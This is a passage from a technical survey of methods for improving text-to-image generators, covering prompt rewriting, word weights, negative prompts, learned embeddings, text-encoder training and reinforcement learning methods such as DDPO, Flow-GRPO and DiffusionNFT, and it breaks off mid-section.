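Most of the improvement came before the rules evolved. A capable language model with decent instructions doubled the score on the knowledge task, because it can work out the answer and put it in the prompt. If a prompt asks for the national flower of China, the rewriter can write "peony", so the generator doesn't have to infer it. The evolved rules then added between 4 and 8 points.

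Human annotators also compared 400 pairs of images for requests outside the three tasks. They preferred the evolved rules in 56% of cases and the starting rules in 30%, and saw no difference in 14%. This result is more reassuring than the automatic scores, which rely on a model judge like the one that guided the search.

The rules are readable, and they differ from one generator to another. For exact counts, the rule in the library for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro is to describe every object individually, while the rule in the library for Qwen-Image-2.0 is to split the objects into small groups and state subtotals. Someone who wants six cups would describe each cup in a Seedream prompt, but might ask for two rows of three in a Qwen-Image prompt. Both libraries improved their generators' scores, but *PEvolve* evolved a separate library for each generator and did not test whether one generator's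 rules would help another.

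## Word weights, negative prompts, embeddings and the text encoder

A prompt rewriter can change only the wording. Developers can also intervene between the words and the image network by changing how much each word counts, giving the generator a second prompt to steer away from, learning vectors that match no word, or retraining the text encoder.

### Weighting and timing single words

Many Stable Diffusion users were already setting word weights by hand when *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. Its system, Prompt Auto-Editing (PAE), adds words to the user's prompt as Promptist does, but also gives each added word a weight and a range of denoising steps. Denoising runs from 1 to 0, so in "portrait of a beautiful forest goddess, [beauty: 0.5→0: 0.75]", "beauty" acts only in the second half, at three quarters of its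 normal strength.

Mo and colleagues first trained PAE's language model, GPT-2 Medium, to add modifiers, using about 450,000 prompts. They kept only prompts whose modifiers had raised the aesthetic score while lowering the CLIP similarity by less than 0.01. During reinforcement learning (PPO), the model then tried out settings for each added word, choosing one of three ranges (all the steps, the first half or the second half) and one of five weights from 0.5 to 1.5, for a total of 15 combinations. Words between the same two commas shared a setting.

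With $x$ for an image from the user's prompt $c$ and $x'$ for one from the edited prompt, the reward was the average of

$$R=\min\big(g_{\text{CLIP}}(c,x')-0.28,\,0\big)+\min\big(g_{\text{Pick}}(c,x')-18,\,0\big)+\alpha\big[g_{\text{aes}}(x')-\beta\,g_{\text{aes}}(x)\big].$$

As in Promptist's reward, CLIP similarity can lower the reward but never raise it, and the same is true of PickScore. A fall in CLIP similarity from 0.28 to 0.26 lowers the reward by only 0.02 here, compared with 0.4 in Promptist, so PickScore has to be the main term keeping the picture close to the request.

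Mo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0, which removes the original image from the formula. The original image's score does not depend on the added words, so including it should not change which words are best, but it evidently affected training. With $\beta=1$, the aesthetic score was 5.54 instead of 6.04. That is about the same as for the unedited prompts, so the model had probably learned to add almost nothing.

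The table compares PAE with Promptist on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The PickScore columns show how often an image from the edited prompt scored at least as high as one from the short prompt.

| Source of prompts | PickScore, Promptist | PickScore, PAE | Aesthetic score, Promptist | Aesthetic score, PAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexica | 68.4% | 73.9% | 6.11 | 6.12 |
| DiffusionDB | 62.3% | 64.4% | 6.06 | 6.07 |
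| COCO photo captions | 53.4% | 53.8% | 6.15 | 6.09 |

PAE's advantage is small and almost disappears on the photo captions, where GPT-2 without further training already reached 51.2%. The full system raised the first-stage model's aesthetic score only from 6.03 to 6.07.

The trained model applied most style and texture words more often in the second half of denoising than in the first. Mo and colleagues attribute this to details forming late. Their evidence is a count of the model's choices, and one of their examples fits this explanation badly. For a picture of a red horse, using "detailed" in only the first 15% of the steps gave more natural textures than using it throughout.

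Anyone can read and edit PAE's output. But PAE requires changes to how the generator encodes text, so it cannot run on a commercial service that accepts only a plain prompt.

### Guidance and negative prompts

Negative prompts work through classifier-free guidance, a way of strengthening a prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict noise both with and without a description of the image, by replacing the description with an empty one, $\varnothing$, at random during training. At each denoising step the network makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

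$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Ho and Salimans write this with $w=\gamma-1$. At $\gamma=1$, only the prediction with the prompt remains. Experiments on Stable Diffusion often use $\gamma=7.5$. If the network predicts 0.30 for one number in the array without the prompt and 0.34 with it, guidance at 7.5 gives 0.60, well above both predictions.

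This helps because, by Bayes' rule, the probability of a description given an image is proportional to $p(x|c)/p(x)$. If the predictions were exact, the difference between them would give the direction in which the image becomes easier to recognise as matching the description. Exaggerating this difference produces clearer examples of the prompt but reduces variety. Real networks are inexact, so the argument motivates the formula but doesn't guarantee that it works.

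A negative prompt $n$, such as "blurry, cropped", takes the place of the empty one:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,n)+\gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,n)\big].$$

The ratio is now $p(x|c)/p(x|n)$, so the image moves towards the prompt and away from the negative prompt. This takes no extra time, because guidance already needs two predictions per step. It also avoids the trouble generators have with negation. Writing "no scallions" in an ordinary prompt still sends the word "scallions" to the generator, whereas putting "scallions" in the negative prompt subtracts the prediction for that word. If $\gamma=1$, however, $n$ cancels out of the formula, so a generator without guidance ignores negative prompts.

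Ogezi and Shi (2024), in *Optimizing Negative Prompts for Enhanced Aesthetics and Fidelity in Text-To-Image Generation*, trained a small language model, T5, to write negative prompts. Their system, NegOpt, first learned to imitate the negative prompts in 5,790 posts with at least 20 likes on Playground AI, a site where people share generated images. It then trained with PPO on 466 of the most popular posts. The reward gave the aesthetic score five times the weight of either CLIP similarity or the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety. The human rank in the table is the average rank among six methods, and lower is better.

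| Negative prompt | Inception Score | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.58 | 32.16 | 6.08 | 3.42 |
| The user's own | 6.82 | 30.98 | 6.28 | 2.96 |
| NegOpt, imitation only | 7.16 | 30.58 | 6.28 | 2.82 |
| NegOpt, imitation and PPO | 7.08 | 30.88 | 6.30 | 2.90 |

Most of the benefit comes from having a negative prompt at all. Reinforcement learning raised the aesthetic score by 0.02, but human judges slightly preferred the version without it.

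The published examples suggest why there was so little left to gain. NegOpt produced the same negative prompt for a charcoal wolf and a portrait of a woman, beginning "elongated body, cropped image, red eyes". For a cottage in the woods, it added only "poorly drawn hands" at the end. The model seems to have learned one all-purpose list, which a user could paste in every time.

A search for each prompt can find more specific words. *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a search that draws candidates for the negative prompt from antonyms of the user's words. For "a very big building with a mounted clock", the resulting negative prompt included "mildly" and "tiny". The search found improved prompts more easily among these antonyms than among rewordings of the prompt itself. The paper tentatively attributes this to the usual negative prompt being an empty string,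 which leaves more room for improvement.

### Vectors that match no word

Some things are hard to describe in words, such as the exact pattern on a particular teapot. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the object from three to five pictures.

A text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table. Textual inversion adds a made-up word, $S_*$, to the table and searches for the vector $v$ that makes sentences such as "a photo of $S_*$" reproduce the user's pictures. With $\tau$ for the text encoder and $c_v$ for such a sentence, it solves

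$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,t,\tau(c_v)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

This is the generator's ordinary training loss, but the gradient changes only $v$, while the weights of the encoder and the image network stay fixed. The search starts from the vector of a rough description, such as "cat", and takes 5,000 steps.

Afterwards the user can write "an oil painting of $S_*$" or combine two learned words in one sentence. Gal and colleagues compared the results with images made from human descriptions of up to 30 words, and the learned word kept fine details that the descriptions lost. But people can't interpret $v_*$ by reading it, because it is a list of numbers that may not be close to the vector of any real word. The only way to find out what it means is to generate images with it.

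Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to negative prompts in *ReNeg*, using gradients from a reward model, HPSv2.1, instead of example pictures. They optimised the vectors that replace the empty prompt in the guidance formula, starting from the empty prompt's encoding and training on 10,000 prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, these are 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 59,000 numbers.

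On the HPSv2 benchmark, averaged over its four image styles, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 25.2 with no negative prompt and 26.8 with a handwritten one. The learned embedding raised this to 31.1, and up to ten more training steps for each prompt raised it to 31.9. These scores overstate the method's benefit because HPSv2.1 was also its training reward. PickScore, which was not used in training, rose from 18.40 to 19.90, compared with 19.14 for the handwritten prompt.

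Because the embedding consists of text-encoder outputs, it also works in other generators that share the encoder. It raised the aesthetic quality score of the video generator ZeroScope from 49.9 to 58.7, though the videos flickered slightly more. Li and colleagues also used the embedding as an ordinary prompt to see what it depicts. The resulting pictures had muted colours and no clear content, whereas those from a handwritten negative prompt still showed recognisable textures.

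ReNeg's embedding lies in the space of text embeddings but has no recognisable meaning, so the structure of that space cannot guarantee a meaningful result. This bears on a claim by Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025) in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*. Their method adjusts the empty prompt's embedding at generation time, and they say it prevents reward hacking because the space has a meaningful structure. They also report that the method does well on rewards it was not optimising.

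Embeddings can also change while the picture forms. Na, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, take the generator's current estimate of the finished image, score it with a reward model, and move the prompt's embedding in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$\hat{c}_t=c+\rho\,\frac{\nabla_c h_t}{\|\nabla_c h_t\|}.$$

Here $c$ is the original embedding, $h_t$ is the score of the estimate at step $t$, and $\rho$ is a fixed distance. Each update starts from $c$, so the embedding stays within $\rho$ of the prompt's original embedding. PAE's timing is set before generation begins. This method instead responds to the image as it is generated, but it must compute gradients through the generator and the reward model for every image.

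### Training the text encoder

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder without changing it. CLIP learned to match images with captions, which does not necessarily teach an encoder everything a generator needs to know about a sentence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TextCraftor*, therefore trained the encoder itself. (Both surnames also head the ReNeg paper, but the researchers are different.)

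Training needs only prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws an image in 25 steps, and reward models score it. The gradient of the score passes back through the last few denoising steps and the prompt's embedding to the encoder's weights, while the image network stays frozen. The rewards were PickScore, HPSv2, an aesthetic score and the CLIP similarity between image and prompt. Training on the aesthetic score or PickScore alone, without the CLIP term, made the generator produce much the same image whatever the prompt.

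The same method can train the image network, which allows a direct comparison on 1,632 test prompts.

| Part trained | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 18.83 | 0.270 |
| Text encoder | 5.88 | 19.16 | 0.281 |
| Image network | 6.01 | 19.28 | 0.287 |
| Both | 6.42 | 19.48 | 0.290 |

Training the encoder alone achieved most of the gain from training the image network alone. Training both did best, but it used 10,000 iterations for the encoder and then another 10,000 for the image network, so some of the improvement may come from the longer training. All three scores were also training rewards, so human judgments are a more independent measure. Judges preferred TextCraftor's images to the original model's 71.7% of the time, and to those from an automatic prompt extender 81.3% of the time. Unlike Promptist, that extender was not trained on image rewards.

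The encoder took about 2,300 GPU hours to train, compared with roughly 48 for the RePrompt rewriter, but it adds nothing to image generation time. Li and colleagues also blended the old and new embeddings, which let users adjust images between the original look and the one the reward model scores higher. The new encoder also improved sample images from SDXL, a larger generator, when it replaced one of SDXL's two encoders.

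Timing also mattered in a separate test, where using the new encoder for all 25 denoising steps instead of 15 raised the aesthetic score from 6.53 to 6.58 but lowered HPSv2 from 0.283 to 0.272, close to the untrained model's score.

### Where the textual target ends

Wu and colleagues' survey lists PAE, NegOpt and TextCraftor as textual methods. But TextCraftor changes the text encoder, not the prompt or the image network, so it counts as textual only if the label refers to the kind of data the changed component processes.

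| Method | What training produces | Readable? | Where it can be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAE | Extra words with weights and timing | Yes | Generators adapted to accept such settings |
| NegOpt | A negative prompt | Yes | Generators that use guidance |
| Textual inversion | One vector at the encoder's input | No | The model that learned it |
| ReNeg | Vectors in place of the empty prompt | No | Guided generators with the same encoder |
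| TextCraftor | New encoder weights | No | Generators with the same encoder |

Naming the component that a method changes is more informative than grouping methods by data, which hides what a developer needs in order to use them. TextCraftor, a weight update on the text side, requires access to the model's weights and gradients, a large amount of computation, and pictures to show what has changed. In these respects it resembles training the image network more than rewriting a prompt. Grouping by data still has some merit, because a text encoder can be reused in other generators, as TextCraftor's was, while changes to an image network usually stay with that network.

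The line between inputs and weights is partly a convention. The vectors in an encoder's lookup table are learned weights, and textual inversion adds a row to that table. *ReNeg* likewise describes the negative embedding as "part of the model parameters". The encoder is also not always a separate model. In the latent diffusion model that Gal and colleagues used, the encoder and the image network were trained together from the start.

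The boundary is harder to draw in newer generators, because their text encoder is often a large language model that could also write prompts. Qwen-Image, for example, encodes text with Qwen2.5-VL. In *Think-Then-Generate*, Kou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained this encoder to reason about a request, write a fuller prompt and then encode that prompt for the image network. Given "Holiday celebrating the birth of Jesus Christ", the original Qwen-Image tended to depict Jesus, while the trained version drew a Christmas celebration.

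Kou and colleagues measured the effect on WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require knowledge of culture, time, space and science. Qwen-Image scored 0.61. Instructing the untrained encoder to reason about the prompt and rewrite it raised the score to 0.65. Training only the encoder, on examples for 7,000 prompts, raised it to 0.74. Reinforcement learning on both the encoder and the image network then raised it to 0.79, so the encoder-only training accounted for half of the total gain.

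That stage could have helped by improving the wording, changing how the encoder represents it, or both. Kou and colleagues plotted the embeddings before and after training and found that they overlapped, which suggests that the representation changed little. But their plot has only two dimensions and could miss differences that matter to the image network. Encoding the new prompts with the original weights would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, the rewritten prompt is only a partial record of what training changed, and the same text may produce a different picture in the original Qwen-Image.

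## Updating the generator by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train the image generator itself. The generator draws images, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more probable. The method needs only the score, so the scorer can be an object detector, a program that measures file size, or anything else that returns a number.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

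To make a good image more probable, an algorithm needs the image's current probability. For a diffusion model, this cannot be computed in practice, because it is a sum over all the denoising paths that could end in that image. Two papers from May 2023, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), avoid the problem by working with the probability of each denoising step instead. Both treat denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a sequence of choices in reinforcement learning.

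| Term | Meaning in denoising |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy array $x_t$ |
| Action | The next, slightly cleaner array $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | The probability $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ of that action |
| Reward | Zero until the last step, then $R(x_0,c)$ |

The policy has a simple form if the sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, as the older diffusion samplers do. The network supplies a mean $\mu_\theta$, the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size $\sigma_t$, and the log-probability of the step is

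$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}.$$

Suppose the network's mean for one number in the array is 0.30, and adding noise gives 0.35. Training moves the mean towards 0.35 if the finished image scores well and away from 0.35 if it scores badly. Small random variations that lead to high scores therefore become more likely.

The rule for the update follows in three lines. The expected reward for a prompt is an average over whole paths from pure noise to image:

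$$J(\theta)=\int p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,R(x_0,c)\,dx_{0:T}.$$

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of $J$ back into an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\big].$$

The log-probability of a path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, plus a term for the starting noise that does not depend on $\theta$. So

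$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient of denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), Black and colleagues' method. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiated. They subtracted a running mean for each prompt from the reward and divided by a running standard deviation, much as GRPO later did with a group of samples. They also reused each batch of 256 images for four updates, using PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The clipping limit was 0.0001, far tighter than is usual in reinforcement learning.

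The DDPO experiments started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and some of the rewards were for qualities that are hard to express in a prompt. To make the image file smaller, the generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left. To raise the aesthetic score, it turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings. DDPO gained more on these tasks than reward-weighted regression, an older method that trains a generator on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss and gives high-scoring images more weight. That method treats a whole image as one decision and has to approximate the image's likelihood.

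Another reward measured how closely a vision-language model's description of the image matched the prompt. The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities. At first, the generator never succeeded on "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given the algorithm nothing to reinforce. Its results on the prompt improved as it learned from easier ones. The generator also improved on new animals and on an activity outside the training set, taking an exam. Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like during training, although the reward did not specify a style.

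### A charge for leaving the original model

Nothing in the policy gradient keeps images recognisable. When Black and colleagues rewarded large files, the generator eventually produced noise, and for their examples they picked the last usable version of each model by hand. Fan and colleagues added the KL penalty instead. Comparing the final images of two models directly would again require the unknown probabilities, so they used an upper bound:

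$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0|c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big).$$

The bound holds because models that produce different pictures must follow different paths, while models that follow different paths can still produce the same pictures. Each term on the right compares two Gaussians with the same noise variance, so it is easy to compute as $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$. The exact gradient also includes a term for how early steps affect later penalties, but DPOK drops this term to save computation.

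DPOK trained a LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, mostly for one prompt at a time. For the prompt "Four roses", the original model generated images of whiskey because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. After training, it generated flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on 183 varied prompts at once raised the ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score stayed about the same.

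In 2023 the evidence for the penalty was weak. DPOK's green rabbits came out oversaturated and oddly shaped without it, but that test used a single prompt. Black and colleagues then used DDPO, with no penalty, to train one model on DPOK's four main prompts. After the same 20,000 scored images, it scored better than DPOK's four models. The aesthetic score began to fall soon afterwards, but only for "four wolves in the park". Later, larger experiments with newer generators supported the penalty much more strongly.

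Both methods are now outdated as tools because they were developed with Stable Diffusion 1 and small sets of prompts, but their description of denoising is still current. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) uses the same states and actions for generators that need only a few steps.

### Adding noise to a deterministic sampler

An unmodified flow-matching model does not fit this description because its deterministic sampler gives no probabilities for individual steps. It also explores very little, since only the starting noise varies.

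In Flow-GRPO, Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the deterministic equation with a stochastic one that gives the same distribution of arrays at every noise level. With time running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), a step of size $\Delta$ becomes

$$x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}} .$$

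The expression in round brackets is the network's estimate of the noise already in the array, since substituting $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ and $v=\epsilon-x_0$ reduces it to $\epsilon$. The sampler removes some extra old noise to offset the new noise it adds.

The number that started at −0.4 and should end at 0.8 is at 0.2 halfway through, at $t=0.5$, with a velocity of −1.2. A deterministic step of 0.1 always moves it to 0.32. With $a=0.7$, the stochastic step instead draws from a Gaussian with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.22, so the algorithm can try different values and adjust their probabilities.

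The two equations agree exactly only for very small steps. With 40 steps, the pictures from the two samplers look the same, but with 10, the stochastic ones show drifting colours and blurred detail. Liu, Liu and colleagues could still train on the 10-step pictures because GRPO only compares pictures within a group, and all of them have the same defects. Cutting the steps from 40 to 10 made training more than four times faster with no loss in final reward, though going down to 5 brought no consistent gain. The model learned slowly with the noise level set to $a=0.1$ and well at 0.7, but far too much noise ruined the pictures and reduced every reward to zero.

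### What Flow-GRPO achieved

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 by 512 pixels on 24 GPUs. They used groups of 24 images, a LoRA of rank 32, and 10 steps in training but the normal 40 in testing. The published formula divides by the group's standard deviation, but *CANDOR* (2026) points out that the code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Using the whole batch avoids GRPO's usual bias towards very easy and very hard prompts.

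The overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Position improved most, from 0.24 to 0.99, followed by counting, from 0.50 to 0.95. The score on prompts with two objects in two colours rose from 0.52 to 0.86. The training prompts came from GenEval's templates, with the test prompts removed and extra weight on the tasks where the base model was weak, so they closely resembled the test prompts.

Some of the skill carried over to prompts unlike those used in training. A version trained on 60 kinds of object scored 0.90 on 20 other kinds, compared with 0.64 for the base model. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations are quite different, the score for two-dimensional positioning rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the texture score fell from 0.73 to 0.72. These results don't measure how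 often the base model could already produce a correct picture if given several tries.

In the text-rendering task, the model had to draw signs with a given wording. The reward was one minus the share of characters that would need correcting, so "OPFN" for "OPEN" scored 0.75. Accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The reward for human preference was PickScore, which rose from 21.72 to 23.31. Both rewards were also used as the test measures, which makes the gains look more certain than they are.

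The table also includes two measures that were not used in training, ImageReward and DeQA (which rates technical image quality). Both were computed on a separate set of varied prompts.

| Trained on | KL penalty | Score on the training reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
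| Rendered text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Rendered text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On GenEval and text, the penalty barely reduced the reward and preserved nearly all of the image quality. The 2023 experiments did not provide this support for the penalty. However, all the measures come from models, and the main results include no human ratings of the trained generator's images.

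*DanceGRPO* (2025) appeared in the same month and also brought GRPO to image generators. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes both systems as DDPO's decision process combined with GRPO. DanceGRPO covers diffusion models as well as flow-matching models, and video as well as images. Its largest reported gain over a baseline is 181%. This line of work then grew very fast. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists offshoots in video, speech and 3D generation, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares variants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One of them, TempFlow-GRPO, reached 0.97 on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed 5,600 to reach 0.95. Differences this small near the top of an ageing benchmark are weak evidence for preferring one method over another.

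### Training on the noising process

All the methods so far follow the generator's steps from noise to image and adjust them. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the finished images and their scores. It adds fresh noise to the images and trains the network much as it was originally trained. This needs no step probabilities, so the images can come from any sampler, including the ordinary deterministic one.

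The method first turns each score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1. An image at the average for its prompt gets 0.5, a much better one gets 1 and a much worse one gets 0. It then noises the image to a random level, which gives the usual target velocity $v=\epsilon-x_0$, and lowers the loss

$$r\,\|v^{+}-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^{-}-v\|^2,$$

$$v^{+}=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^{-}=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta .$$

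Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the image, and $\beta$ is a hyperparameter unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. With $\beta=1$, $v^{+}$ is the new prediction and $v^{-}$ is its reflection through $v_{\text{old}}$.

Suppose the old prediction for one number is −1.0 and the velocity that leads to the finished image is −1.2. If the image is good ($r=1$), the loss is lowest when the new prediction is −1.2, so the network learns to draw that image. If the image is bad ($r=0$), the loss is lowest when the mirrored prediction is −1.2, which puts the new prediction at −0.8, away from the image. For an average image ($r=0.5$), the two effects cancel and the prediction stays at −1.0.

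When Zheng and colleagues removed the push away from bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once, although language models often do well when they train only on their good answers. Training was also unstable when they always generated images with the newest weights, so they used a model that lagged behind the one being trained, slightly at first and more later.

DiffusionNFT also does without classifier-free guidance. It raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps, but the 0.24 was measured with guidance switched off. With guidance, as people normally use it, the model scores 0.63 before this training. Part of the gain therefore replaces what guidance already provided, though the trained model needs half as many predictions per picture. In direct comparisons on four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

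The three Flow-GRPO models in the table were each trained on one reward. A further experiment trained one model on five: GenEval, rendered text, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity.

| Model | GenEval | Text | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Base, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
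| Flow-GRPO on text | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

Training on PickScore alone lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.54, so a generator's images can become more appealing while matching the prompt less accurately. Training on five rewards avoided that trade-off. The aesthetic score and ImageReward were not among the five, but they give high scores to much the same pictures as PickScore and HPSv2.1, so they are a weak independent check.

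*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the approach to generators that learn the average velocity over a time interval instead of the velocity at each moment.

### Scoring each step

In Flow-GRPO, a step that spoiled the picture still gets credit if later steps repaired it. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, score the steps separately. They take the noisy array before and after a step, finish both deterministically, and score the two resulting pictures. The difference is the reward for the step:

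$$\Delta R_t=R_{t-1}-R_t .$$

If the picture would have scored 21.0 before the step and 21.6 after it, the step's reward is 0.6. Over a whole path, these rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the picture the starting noise would have given by itself, so steps no longer get credit for a lucky start. GRPO then compares each step's reward with the rewards for the same step in the other images of the group.

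The step scores also revealed a problem with the usual way of adding noise. At Flow-GRPO's noise setting of 0.7, almost every sampled path lost reward at one of the last steps, so the noise there did harm and produced hardly any good variations to learn from. DenseGRPO sets the noise for each step separately, raising it where gains and losses are about equally common and lowering it where one is much more common than the other.

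The base model was again Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GenEval reached 0.97 and text accuracy 0.95, both slightly above Flow-GRPO, and PickScore reached 24.64, compared with 23.31 for Flow-GRPO. Technical quality, measured by DeQA, was lower than Flow-GRPO's, at 3.83 versus 4.01 after GenEval training and 4.06 versus 4.22 after PickScore training. Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking, so the more precise credit assignment partly helped the model exploit the scorer.

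The scores for unfinished pictures also have to be accurate. Finishing each picture in a single step gave worse results than Flow-GRPO, probably because reward models are trained on clean images and score blurry ones inaccurately. Finishing every picture properly took 19 GPU hours for 20 training steps, compared with 11 for the single-step method.

### A reward from a model that reads images

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had plenty of room to improve. Newer generators make subtler mistakes, and reward models such as PickScore are small and learned from limited data. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) worked with two stronger generators, Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, and took the reward from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, without collecting human labels or training a reward model.

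They show the model the image with the instruction "Describe this image in detail". Instead of letting it write an answer, they measure how probable it finds the original prompt as that answer:

$$R(x,c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\log p_M\big(c_i\mid c_{<i},\,x,\,q\big),$$

where $M$ is the vision-language model, $q$ the instruction and $c_i$ the $i$-th token of the prompt. If the prompt mentions a blue umbrella and the picture shows a red one, the token "blue" becomes less probable and the reward falls. The same image and prompt always get the same score, which is not true when a model writes out a rating. With the same vision-language model, this reward also worked better than asking for a rating.

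Many tokens are easy to guess from the words before them, whatever the picture shows, but a token that is equally probable for all the images in a group does not affect the comparison between them. A small error with a long prompt is a bigger problem, because it affects only a few of several hundred tokens.

Qwen3-VL wrote the training prompts by describing about 100,000 images in 200 to 400 words each. The training algorithm, Advantage Weighted Matching, multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss by each image's advantage. Like DiffusionNFT, it can use the deterministic sampler. Training on 32 GPUs took about 100 hours for Z-Image and about 200 hours for Qwen-Image-2512.

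A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared images from the original and trained generators for 2,000 new descriptions. It judged the trained Z-Image more faithful to the prompt in 61.5% of cases and the original in 34.7%. For Qwen-Image-2512, the figures were 53.3% and 37.0%. The judge was independent of the reward, but the test descriptions came from the same model and collection as the training prompts, and no people took part in the comparison.

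Gains were smaller on benchmarks with other kinds of prompt. GenEval scores rose from 0.75 to 0.82 for Z-Image and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Qwen-Image-2512, mainly through better counting, positions and colours. On DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, Z-Image gained one point out of 100 and Qwen-Image-2512 only 0.2. Both generators started from higher scores than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but they also were not trained on GenEval's templates. Their GenEval gains of 0.05 to 0.07 are therefore probably a better guide to how much reinforcement learning helps with prompts in general than Flow-GRPO's gain of 0.32.

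## Updating the generator by reward gradients and preference pairs

A policy gradient uses only the reward's value, a single number per image. If the scorer is a neural network, training can instead use its gradient, which shows how each pixel value should change to raise the score, and pass it back through the denoising steps. Developers can also train the generator directly on pairs of images if they know which image in each pair people preferred.

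### Passing the gradient back through the steps

With the deterministic sampler, each denoising step is a function of the array before it, $x_{t-1}=f_\theta(x_t,c)$, and the finished image is the result of $T$ such functions in a row. The chain rule gives the gradient of the reward:

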